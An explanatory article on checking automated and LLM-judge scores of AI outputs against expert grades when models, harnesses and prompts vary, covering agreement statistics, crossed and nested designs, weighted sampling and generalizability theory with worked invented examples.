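# Checking automated scores of AI outputs against expert grades when test conditions vary

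## Automated scores, expert grades and the conditions that can separate them

An automated grader is a program that scores an AI system's output without a person. For example, a unit test runs generated code and records whether it does what the task required, and a string match compares an answer with an answer key. When there is no key, evaluators often use a second language model, called a judge, to score the output using a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a description of what earns each score.

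Evaluators usually check an automated grader against expert grades, which are scores from people qualified in the subject. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union, so this advice is close to an official position. But evaluators usually check a grader on outputs from one set-up and then use it on outputs from others, which may involve a new model, a new prompt or new software around the model. The original sample may not represent these outputs, and if the grader errs differently on them, it can rank the worse system higher.

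Even simple graders can disagree with informed people. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code-based graders as fast, inexpensive and reproducible, but warns that they are brittle when a valid answer doesn't match the expected pattern. In one test, the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked this as a failure, although Anthropic says the solution was better for the customer than the expected one.

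Expert grades also depend on how they are produced. *iRULER* (2026), which describes a system that helps people revise their writing, checked an automated judge against two expert English tutors on 96 essays. The tutors did not know which kind of feedback had shaped each essay. Both tutors marked 24 of the essays, and the reference score for those was the average of their marks. They split the other 72 between them, so the reference score for three quarters of the essays came from one tutor.

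### What changes the output and what changes the grade

A condition is a setting under which a system produces an output or a grader scores it. Conditions on the output side include the prompt, the model, the deployment settings and the scaffold, also called a harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

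Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several attempts, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. The Institute cites research in which the gains were comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute. Two evaluators who test the same model with different amounts of elicitation can therefore accurately report very different results.

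The grading conditions are the choice of judge, the wording of the rubric and the scale. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two judges mark research reports by three commercial systems on 65 questions, using 931 rubric criteria written by AI researchers. OpenAI's system scored 0.620 under Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.771 under Gemini 3 Flash. Switching from Claude to Gemini raised the score of Google's system by 0.118 but that of xAI's by only 0.039. Both judges ranked Google's system first, though its lead over OpenAI's was statistically significant only under Claude. Experts wrote the criteria but did not grade these reports, so the results don't show which judge was more accurate.

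The International Network advises keeping the scoring of outputs the same across a comparison, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. This is sensible, but a fixed grader can still make different errors under different conditions. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reviews several known biases in automated judges, towards longer answers, text by the same model, and certain styles and keywords. Suppose a new scaffold makes a model write longer answers. A judge that favours length will give them higher scores whether or not their quality changes. Length is then a confounder, a property that affects the automated score and is also related to the condition.

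### One model, two harnesses

Scores can differ greatly between test conditions without any grading error. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which a player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the first came from the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

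The two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, the amount of computation the model spends before it acts. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. At high effort, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. The effect of reasoning effort depended on the harness. In the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. Effort made little difference in the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra still scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off.

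The score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with the median number among people who completed that level. The games are deterministic and their goals are fixed, so an expert who recounted the actions should get the same number. The extra points therefore reflect better play.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's later runs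 with Astra support the same conclusion.

Which score is fair depends on its use. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between providers, and the Provider Adapter harness as a measure of a model with the features its developer built for it. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, applied a different criterion when he responded to an earlier OpenAI result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings open to every customer, provided that testers report settings and cost. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread, which TNW had also printed, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison met neither ARC Prize's criterion nor Chollet's. The 7.8% came from the Standard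 harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

No validation of the grader would have caught that mistake, since the grader was right both times. The problem is worse for essays, research reports and medical advice, where a higher score under a new scaffold may reflect better work, more lenient grading, or both, and only grades from a second source can show which.

### Criterion validity

In psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, this kind of check is a test of criterion validity, the extent to which a measure relates to an outcome it ought to track, called the criterion. Here the measure is the automated score and the criterion is the expert grade. Agreement between two judges does not establish criterion validity. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, notes that judges can agree with one another without agreeing with experts, and asks for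 a separate expert check with its sampling fixed in advance.

To test concurrent validity, evaluators collect the automated scores and the criterion, here the expert grades, at about the same time. For example, they might sample a hundred outputs, run the automated grader on them, and have experts grade the same outputs that week. To test predictive validity, they collect the expert grades later. They might check whether a scaffold's automated score in testing predicts the grades experts give its outputs after six months of use.

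Good concurrent validity does not by itself establish predictive validity, since it shows only how well automated scores matched expert grades when the evaluators took their sample. The *iRULER* check was concurrent, as are most checks of judges. An evaluator who then applies the judge to next month's model is predicting that the match will hold. The textbook distinction concerns only time, but with a new scaffold or user population, the evaluator must also generalize from one kind of output to another, which may be the larger step.

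### Measures of agreement

Paired grading means scoring the same output with both the automated grader and an expert. Write $a_i$ for the automated score of output $i$, $e_i$ for its expert grade, and $n$ for the number of outputs. The gap is $a_i - e_i$. Two measures use it directly:

$$\text{mean gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-e_i)\qquad\qquad \text{mean absolute error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i-e_i|$$

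The mean gap is positive when the grader gives higher scores than the experts on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a grader that is 3 points too high on half the outputs and 3 points too low on the rest has a mean gap of zero. Its mean absolute error, the average distance from the expert grade, is 3.

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs lie along a straight line:

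$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(e_i-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar e$ are the two averages. It runs from −1 to 1. Because the formula subtracts each average, adding 3 points to every automated score leaves $r$ exactly as it was. Spearman's correlation is the same formula applied to ranks, with tied outputs sharing their average rank. It equals 1 whenever the grader puts the outputs in the experts' order, however uneven the steps between them.

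A grader can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared a judge with three human evaluators (two computer science PhDs and a postdoctoral scholar) on 60 examples. On a scale from 0 to 10, the mean gap was only +0.26 and the mean absolute error 0.75, but Pearson's correlation was 0.34 and Spearman's 0.33. A Pearson correlation of 0.34 means that a straight-line fit to the judge's scores accounts for about 12% of the variation in human scores (0.34 squared). The paper calls the agreement practically meaningful. That may be true for averages over many answers, but it is hard to accept for telling a good answer from a middling one, although a narrow spread of grades can by itself lower a correlation. Rao and Callison-Burch report nearly the reverse on a set of chatbot conversations,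 where a judge scored 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1 but had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with reference labels.

A drop in scoring error can also mislead, because a grader that gives every essay roughly the average mark will often land near the human score without distinguishing better essays from worse ones. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), graded examples moved the LLM judges' essay scores towards the human average, but the judges' ability to rank the essays remained indistinguishable from zero.

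For categories such as pass and fail, the natural starting point is the share of outputs on which the two graders agree, $p_o$. Some of that agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa removes it:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_k p_k\,q_k$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of outputs that the grader and the expert put in category $k$, so $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each assigned categories at random in those proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the chatbot conversations, the judge matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time, and kappa was 0.642. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 64% of the conversations.

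Plain kappa counts a 7 against an 8 as a failure as complete as a 1 against a 10. For ordered scales, weighted kappa charges each disagreement by its size:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\,o_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\,p_j\,q_k},\qquad w_{jk}=(j-k)^2$$

where $o_{jk}$ is the share of outputs that the grader scored $j$ and the expert scored $k$. With squared weights, as here, a miss of two points costs four times as much as a miss of one. On the four ordered criteria in the same conversations, the judge hit the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Plain kappa would have hidden that.

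Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that graders show with the disagreement to expect by chance:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For two graders and numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two graders' scores for the same output, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two of the $2n$ pooled scores. Alpha is interpreted much like weighted kappa. It can also be used with more than two graders and with missing grades, so it suits studies where each expert marks only part of the sample. With a different measure of distance, it can be used for unordered categories too.

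### Perfect correlations and the wrong winner

These measures can reveal little about a comparison, as an invented example shows. A model attempts the same five tasks under two scaffolds, A and B. Experts and an automated grader score all ten outputs from 1 to 10.

| | Scores on the five tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A, experts | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 5.2 |
| Scaffold A, grader | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 6.2 |
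| Scaffold B, experts | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 4.2 |
| Scaffold B, grader | 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 7.2 |

The experts score A one point higher than B, but the grader scores B one point higher than A. Yet within each scaffold, the grader's score is always the expert grade plus a constant, which is one point under A and three points under B.

| Measure | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | All ten outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
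| Mean gap | +1.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Pearson's correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Spearman's correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Weighted kappa (squared weights) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (numerical scores) | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

An evaluator who looked only at the pooled correlation of 0.90 would probably approve the grader. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) accepted a judge as a reliable proxy with a correlation of only 0.748 with human annotators, because the annotators correlated with one another at just 0.760. Plain kappa, by contrast, underrates the grader here. It is below zero under both scaffolds because the grader never gives the exact expert grade, although it ranks the outputs in the right order.

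The reversal follows from one line of arithmetic. The grader's difference between two conditions equals the experts' difference plus the difference in mean gaps:

$$\bar a_B-\bar a_A=(\bar e_B-\bar e_A)+(\text{mean gap}_B-\text{mean gap}_A)$$

B's lead over A in the automated scores equals the difference in expert grades plus the difference in mean gap between the scaffolds, or $1=-1+2$. A grader that was three points too generous under both scaffolds would have ranked them correctly, because the error would have cancelled. Subtracting the pooled mean gap of 2 from every score still ranks B above A incorrectly, with averages of 5.2 and 4.2. The evaluator needs the mean gap under each scaffold, which requires expert grades from both. This is why crossed designs have both experts and the grader score outputs from every condition.

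The pooled correlation would also have fallen below 1 if the grader had made random errors unrelated to the scaffold. Those errors would make the comparison less precise without biasing it, and more outputs would fix the imprecision. In the invented case, more outputs would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. Dubois and colleagues criticize the standard measures generally for not separating random noise from consistent bias.

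### Four views of an acceptable score

Evaluators approach this problem in four ways, which differ in what they require before relying on a score. The first is to accept an automated grader once it agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The second, which Dubois and colleagues put forward, is to estimate statistically how the difference between grader and expert depends on the scaffold, the model, the length of the answer and other factors. The third is to use a small calibration sample of outputs with both kinds of grade to estimate the grader's error and remove it from the averages. One technique for doing this is prediction-powered inference, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests evaluators consider. The fourth and most demanding is to accept a comparison only if grader and experts measure the same underlying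 quality and outputs of equal quality receive the same expected score in every condition, a property that psychometricians call measurement invariance.

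## Grading the same outputs twice across conditions

Testing any of these views requires paired grades from more than one condition. The most direct way to get them is a simultaneous design, in which experts and the automated grader work over the same period and grade outputs from every condition the evaluator wants to compare.

The evaluator first lists the conditions. Two models under two scaffolds make four combinations of settings, or cells. If the deployment prompt will also vary in later use, it belongs on the list, because paired grades measure the gap only in the cells they come from. The evaluator then runs the same tasks in every cell and samples outputs from each. The number of outputs needed per cell depends on how small a change in the gap matters. The sample should include outputs that the automated grader failed. A review of only passing outputs, such as the review of code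 patches by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, can find false passes but not false failures.

Experts should not know which condition produced an output, so the evaluator removes model names and tool logs and shuffles the order. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a well-blinded mock Thai bar examination. The organisers entered eight language models alongside 42 law students and practitioners and gave them all the same kind of sequence number. Examiners graded the 150 answers blind, and language-model judges later scored the same answers from the same materials.

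Experts should not see the automated score either. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), which tests chatbots for social bias over several turns of conversation, annotators first labelled each case from the guidelines alone. Where their label differed from the automated judge's, the researchers then showed them the judge's label and reasoning, and the annotators accepted many of the judge's labels. The judge's reasons may have been good, or the annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. Either way, annotators who saw the judge's label first would probably have agreed with it more often, and the researchers could not have told how much of that agreement was independent.

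Each expert should grade some outputs from every cell, and several experts should grade a shared subset that also covers every cell. With only one expert grade per output, a two-point gap between the judge and the expert could be either one's error. The shared subset shows how much experts differ, and whether they differ more in some conditions.

Finally, the evaluator freezes the judge by recording its dated version, prompt, rubric and settings, because a provider can change the model behind a name partway through a study. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited papers that use a judge to compare systems and found that 38.8% pinned a judge version, although a human coder with a more generous standard counted 73% in a subsample of 30 papers. Freezing the version is not always enough. When Anand asked judges to grade the same outputs again to test their consistency, 99.8% of the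 repeats initially came back as stored copies of the first response, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

### Crossed and nested designs

Two factors are crossed when every level of one appears with every level of the other. If every expert grades outputs from both scaffolds, experts and scaffolds are crossed. If each expert grades outputs from only one scaffold, experts are nested within scaffolds.

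A nested assignment can make a judge appear to favour one condition when it doesn't. Suppose a judge scores one point above the first expert under both scaffolds, and the second expert marks one point more harshly than the first. If the first expert grades A and the second grades B, the gap is one point under A and two under B. The evaluator would conclude that the judge favours B, although the difference comes entirely from the second expert's severity. In a crossed design, each expert grades outputs from both scaffolds, so their severity affects both gaps equally and cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other.

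| Arrangement | Effects that become inseparable |
|---|---|
| Each expert grades only one condition | A change in the automated grader's gap, and a difference in severity between experts |
| Each judge scores only one condition | A difference in quality, and a difference in generosity between judges |
| Each condition has its own tasks | The effect of the condition, and the difficulty of its tasks |
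| Each condition runs each task once | A lasting tendency of that condition on that task, and chance variation between runs |

The last row applies even to fully crossed designs. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) reports an essay-scoring study that combined 300 writers, two tasks, six encoders (the models that turn an essay into numbers) and four scoring heads (the parts that turn those numbers into a mark). Each combination produced only one score, for a total of 14,400, so the four-way interaction is indistinguishable from random error.

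Nesting can also obscure what a benchmark measures. Anand tested 14 models, each with three prompt configurations, counted every pairing as a system, and analysed the configurations as nested within models. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions for chatbots, 55.7% of the variance between systems came from differences between configurations of the same model. A reader could mistake a leaderboard built this way for a comparison of models, even though more than half the spread came from prompts. The nested analysis also merges a configuration's general effect with its effect on a particular model, so it can't show whether one prompt helps every model or each model needs its own.

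Full crossing soon requires a lot of grading, because each new factor multiplies the number of cells. Three experts can instead each grade a third of the outputs from every cell, plus the shared subset, which avoids the confusion in the table's first row with much less grading.

### Which outputs the experts grade

The simplest choice is a random sample in which every output has the same chance of selection. It represents the pool well but may include too few outputs from small conditions. If 900 outputs come from the usual scaffold and 100 from a new one, a random sample of 50 will contain only about five from the new scaffold. Stratified sampling fixes this by drawing a set number of outputs from each condition.

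A third approach has experts grade the outputs where their grades should be most informative. An evaluator might oversample outputs on which two automated graders disagree, or on which a judge reports low confidence. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares the latter strategy with others. The idea is to favour the outputs expected to contribute most to the estimate's uncertainty, an approach *Metric Match* (2026) describes as importance sampling.

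The resulting sample is deliberately unrepresentative, so each gap needs a weight. If $\pi_i$ is the probability with which the evaluator selected output $i$, the weight is $1/\pi_i$, and the estimated mean gap in condition $c$ is

$$\widehat{\text{gap}}_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i\in S_c}\frac{a_i-e_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $N_c$ is the number of outputs in the condition and $S_c$ is the sample that experts graded. Statisticians call this a Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

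Take an invented condition with 1,000 outputs, on 100 of which two judges disagree. Experts grade 50 of the disputed outputs and 45 of the other 900, so the selection probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05. The mean gap is 4 points among the disputed outputs and 0.5 among the rest. A plain average of the 95 gaps gives 2.3. The weighted estimate counts each disputed output twice and each undisputed one twenty times:

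$$\frac{50\times 2\times 4+45\times 20\times 0.5}{1000}=0.85$$

This estimate is correct for the whole condition, and the unweighted figure is nearly three times too large. However, a few grades strongly affect the estimate. A single undisputed output with a gap of 10 adds 0.2 to it.

A larger sample doesn't correct the bias caused by leaving out sampling weights. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed this with PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated every response. They sampled the responses users had rejected at about twice the rate of the others, then estimated average satisfaction as if the sample were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average fell well below 95%.

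The weights also require selection probabilities that are known and above zero. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a method that starts with a random batch, uses it to predict where the language model will err, and then mixes some uniform sampling into the targeted sampling so that every case has a chance of being selected. This precaution matters when judges' disagreement guides the selection, because judges that make the same mistake agree with each other. In deployed systems, a conversation often reaches a human reviewer after a complaint or a flag. Kawano and colleagues point out that this process usually has no known probabilities, and that the graded cases alone cannot confirm any model of it.

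Hiding a model's answers from annotators does not remove the need to weight a sample that was selected using those answers. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to infer attributes of a speaker from text, oversampled cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels. The main annotators never saw Claude's answers, which protects the new labels from their influence. But the researchers later tested Claude on the same cases, and they warn readers about the circularity. Because the sample overrepresents Claude's disagreements with the original labels, its score there is a poor guide to its score on ordinary cases.

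### An expert check in one cell of eight

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tests whether language models refrain from inferring causes when the evidence shows only a correlation. Four models responded to six business scenarios, each framed as either a request for academic scrutiny or a request for management advice. Each combination was run ten times, giving 480 responses. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models tested, graded every response from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or more counted as maintaining caution. By that measure, the models maintained caution in 91.7% to 100% of academic responses and 6.7% to 18.3% of practical ones.

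Okumura, an econometrics specialist, then graded 50 responses without seeing the judge's scores. The two sets of scores agreed well, with 90% exact matches, a kappa of 0.786 and no difference greater than one point. But all 50 responses came from Claude Opus 4.7's practical condition, one of eight cells.

The headline result compares academic with practical responses, so it depends on the gap between automated scores and expert grades in both conditions. The expert measured that gap only for practical responses. Of the 60 responses in the graded cell, only 11 scored 2 or more, and ten of those answered the same scenario. The expert therefore saw few high scores, whereas nearly all the academic responses received them.

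The drop itself is probably real. For Claude Opus 4.7, the academic average of 2.93 means that 56 of the 60 responses got the top score, so even if the judge had scored each of those one point too high, they would still have counted as cautious. The drop would disappear only if the judge's errors in the academic condition were much larger than those the expert found in the practical one.

Smaller differences are less well supported. After a prompt to reconsider, 71.4% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's incautious practical responses became cautious, compared with 91.8% to 100% for the other three models. Okumura's possible explanations all concern Gemini: its lower starting point, its handling of Japanese prompts and its training. But a judge that scores Gemini's phrasing more severely than its own would produce the same pattern, and no expert graded any of Gemini's responses. Okumura acknowledges most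 of these limits, including that the only expert had also written the rubric.

Spreading the same 50 expert grades over all eight cells would have given about six per cell. That is too few to estimate precisely the gap between the judge and the expert in each cell, but enough to catch a judge that fails badly in one of them. The expert could also have graded without knowing the condition, which was impossible when the whole sample came from a single condition.

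Stratifying a sample doesn't help if the strata leave out the factor under comparison. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbots' answers to different users, stratified 198 answers by domain and user attribute and collected three human ratings of each, but all the answers came from GPT-4o mini. Applying such a check to another model assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error at the same rates there. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that differences in response length, style or prompt type can break this assumption.

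### Generalizability theory

Once an evaluator has crossed grades, the next task is to work out how much of their spread comes from each source. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on educational testing, provides the standard method. It treats a score as a sum of effects. For system $s$, item $i$ and judge $j$,

$$X_{sij}=\mu+\nu_s+\nu_i+\nu_j+\nu_{si}+\nu_{sj}+\nu_{ij}+\nu_{sij,e}$$

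A system is whatever the evaluator wants to compare, such as a model with a particular scaffold. The overall average is $\mu$, and $\nu_s$ is how far the system's average lies above or below it. The term $\nu_j$ is how generously the judge scores in general, and $\nu_{sj}$ is any extra generosity towards this system. The last term combines the three-way interaction with random error. Each effect has its own variance, called a variance component.

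A G-study, short for generalizability study, estimates these components from a crossed sample. The calculation compares mean squares, which are the average squared deviations in a standard analysis of variance. To find the system-by-judge component, the analyst takes the mean square for that interaction, subtracts the residual mean square, and divides by the number of items $n_i$:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{sj}=\frac{MS_{sj}-MS_{sij,e}}{n_i}$$

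With 100 items, an interaction mean square of 500 and a residual mean square of 100, the estimate is $(500-100)/100=4$. Estimates are sometimes negative by chance, and analysts usually report these as zero.

A D-study, or decision study, then uses the components to predict the error of a design that nobody has run yet. For a comparison between systems that all face the same items and the same judges, the error variance of one system's average is

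$$\sigma^2_\delta=\frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i}+\frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j}+\frac{\sigma^2_{sij,e}}{n_i n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of judges. The general difficulty of the items and the general generosity of the judges don't appear, because they affect every system equally. The generalizability coefficient, $\sigma^2_s/(\sigma^2_s+\sigma^2_\delta)$, expresses the result as the share of variance in the averages that reflects differences between systems. By convention, 0.8 is adequate.

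This example uses the invented variances from the calculation above, 4 for system-by-judge and 100 for the residual, with scores from 0 to 100. It ignores the system-by-item term. The table's last column gives the smallest difference between two systems that would be significant at the 95% level, $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$.

| Judges | Items | Gradings per system | Error variance | Smallest detectable difference |
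|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 3.1 |

With a single judge, grading ten times as many items barely helps, because averaging over items shrinks only the errors that vary from item to item. If the judge tends to score a system two points too high, that bias averages two points over the first hundred items and over the next nine hundred. Four judges do much better with fewer than half the gradings, provided their biases differ, because those biases then partly cancel. A single judge also gives the analyst no way to estimate the system-by-judge term, since there is no second judge for comparison.

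### Components from three studies

How best to use a G-study depends on what the scores are for. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, wanted to rank students. Thirty learners of Mandarin each wrote two stories and two emails from the Advanced Placement Chinese exam. Two trained human raters and seven language models scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. Raters were crossed with students and tasks, and tasks were nested within type (story or email). The researchers analysed the human and AI raters separately.

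| Component | Stories, human | Stories, AI | Emails, human | Emails, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Student × task | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Student × rater | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Three-way interaction and error | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

With two stories and two human raters, the coefficient is

$$\frac{0.286}{0.286+\frac{0.093}{2}+\frac{0.059}{2}+\frac{0.068}{4}}\approx 0.755$$

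Two AI raters reach 0.646 with the same design. On emails, humans reach 0.719 and the models 0.514. More AI raters would help with the stories, where the largest source of error is the one in the last row of the table. They would help less with the emails, because the models ranked students differently from one email to the next. Given these components, even an unlimited number of similar AI raters would reach only about 0.61 with two emails, below the figure for two humans.

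The estimates are rough because they come from 30 students and a single pair of human raters. The models, which range from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are all now old. The coefficients measure only consistency within each group, not agreement between the AI raters and the humans.

Anand asked how finely a benchmark can separate AI systems, so systems took the place of students. Nine judges graded answers to four sets of items three times each, on a scale from 0 to 5, and most of the analysis covered 42 systems. On MT-Bench, the variance between systems was 0.044 and the system-by-item variance was 0.286. Anand's results imply a system-by-judge variance of about 0.029, roughly a tenth of the system-by-item variance. But averaging over 30 items reduces the system-by-item term to less than 0.01 and leaves the system-by-judge term at 0.029, so the judge term becomes the largest source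 of error.

This puts a ceiling on what one judge can achieve. As items become unlimited, the coefficient approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s+\sigma^2_{sj}}$$

which was 0.600 for MT-Bench. The height of the ceiling depends heavily on the panel, though. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, an outdated one and a duplicate served by another route. With the six current models that Anand treats as the primary panel, MT-Bench's ceiling rises to 0.798, and the other three sets clear 0.8. The number of judges that MT-Bench needs to reach 0.8 with 30 items falls from 25 to five.

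The wording of the task mattered at least as much. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own template, with a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some questions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched systems, items and judges. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised it to 0.986 in a small test with 11 systems, but the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The algebra does show that adding items can't make up for relying on one judge, but the size of the effect depends on the judge and on what it is asked.

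Anand also used the components to decide how to allocate a fixed number of gradings. On MT-Bench, the best use of 120 gradings per system was 30 items with four judges, and the best use of 1,080 was 108 items with ten judges. Having the same judge repeat a grading was never the best use of the extra grading.

Messing (2026) estimated a different quantity, the error in an average score, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. One application used AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, the industry group that funded the work. Three judges rated 141 responses by four models, using five wordings of the judging prompt and eight repeats. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the estimated average, differences between responses within a hazard category for 20.8%, and the interaction of judge with response for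 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%, but its interaction with the judge added 12.4%. The D-study projected that three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, with nine times as many ratings as one judge and one wording. Using all three judges, five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, with 120 times as many ratings.

Those percentages don't apply to comparisons between models. If the same judges rate every model, their general generosity cancels out, which removes most of the 43.8%. A comparison is still distorted if a judge treats particular models differently, and Messing acknowledges that the analysis leaves out this interaction. In the safety data, each response counts as an item and belongs to one model, so the interaction between judge and response includes any favouritism towards a model. The D-study formula shrinks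 that whole term as items increase, but giving more prompts to the same four models would not shrink the part due to favouritism.

The advice reverses when no judge is involved. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, Messing found that questions contributed about 80% of the variance of the average score and prompt wording under 3%. Adding questions is then the best use of the budget. An evaluator needs a pilot study to know which situation applies, and Messing recommends running a small crossed one before spending most of the budget.

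### Judges that share an error

The division by $n_j$ in the D-study formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent draws. If every judge favours the same system for the same reason, a second judge repeats the first one's error. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the Kish formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

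$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

Kohli (2026) applied it to nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference was the majority label from 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more such judges could never raise that number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

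Judges could make errors on the same items simply because those items are hard, so Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of annotator disagreement. The average correlation fell to 0.060, which suggests that shared difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the original correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a weaker correlation, averaging 0.206, between the errors of ten open-weight models choosing the better of two answers. This made the ten models equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the overlap in their errors.

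When Anand averaged judges in groups of two or three, the system-by-judge variance fell almost exactly as the formula predicts. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a G-study of judges alone measures only how judges differ from one another. If half of each judge's error variance of 4 in the invented case comes from an error they all share, using four judges reduces the individual half from 2 to 0.5 but leaves the shared 2 intact. With 100 items, the true error variance is then 2.75, not 1.25. The G-study would put the system-by-judge component at 2 and count the shared error as a real difference between systems, so the benchmark would appear more reliable as the judges' shared bias grew.

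Answer length may be an example. Anand found that length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public item sets, and the calculation counts that share as signal whether or not experts would consider the longer answers better.

Experts differ in which systems they favor. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, three experts each graded 16 systems on the same 100 articles. Anand found that rater-by-system variance, relative to the differences between systems, was 0.34 for the experts and 0.07 to 0.13 for language-model judges. One expert's grades would therefore be an unreliable reference for comparing systems, which is another reason to have several experts grade a shared subset.

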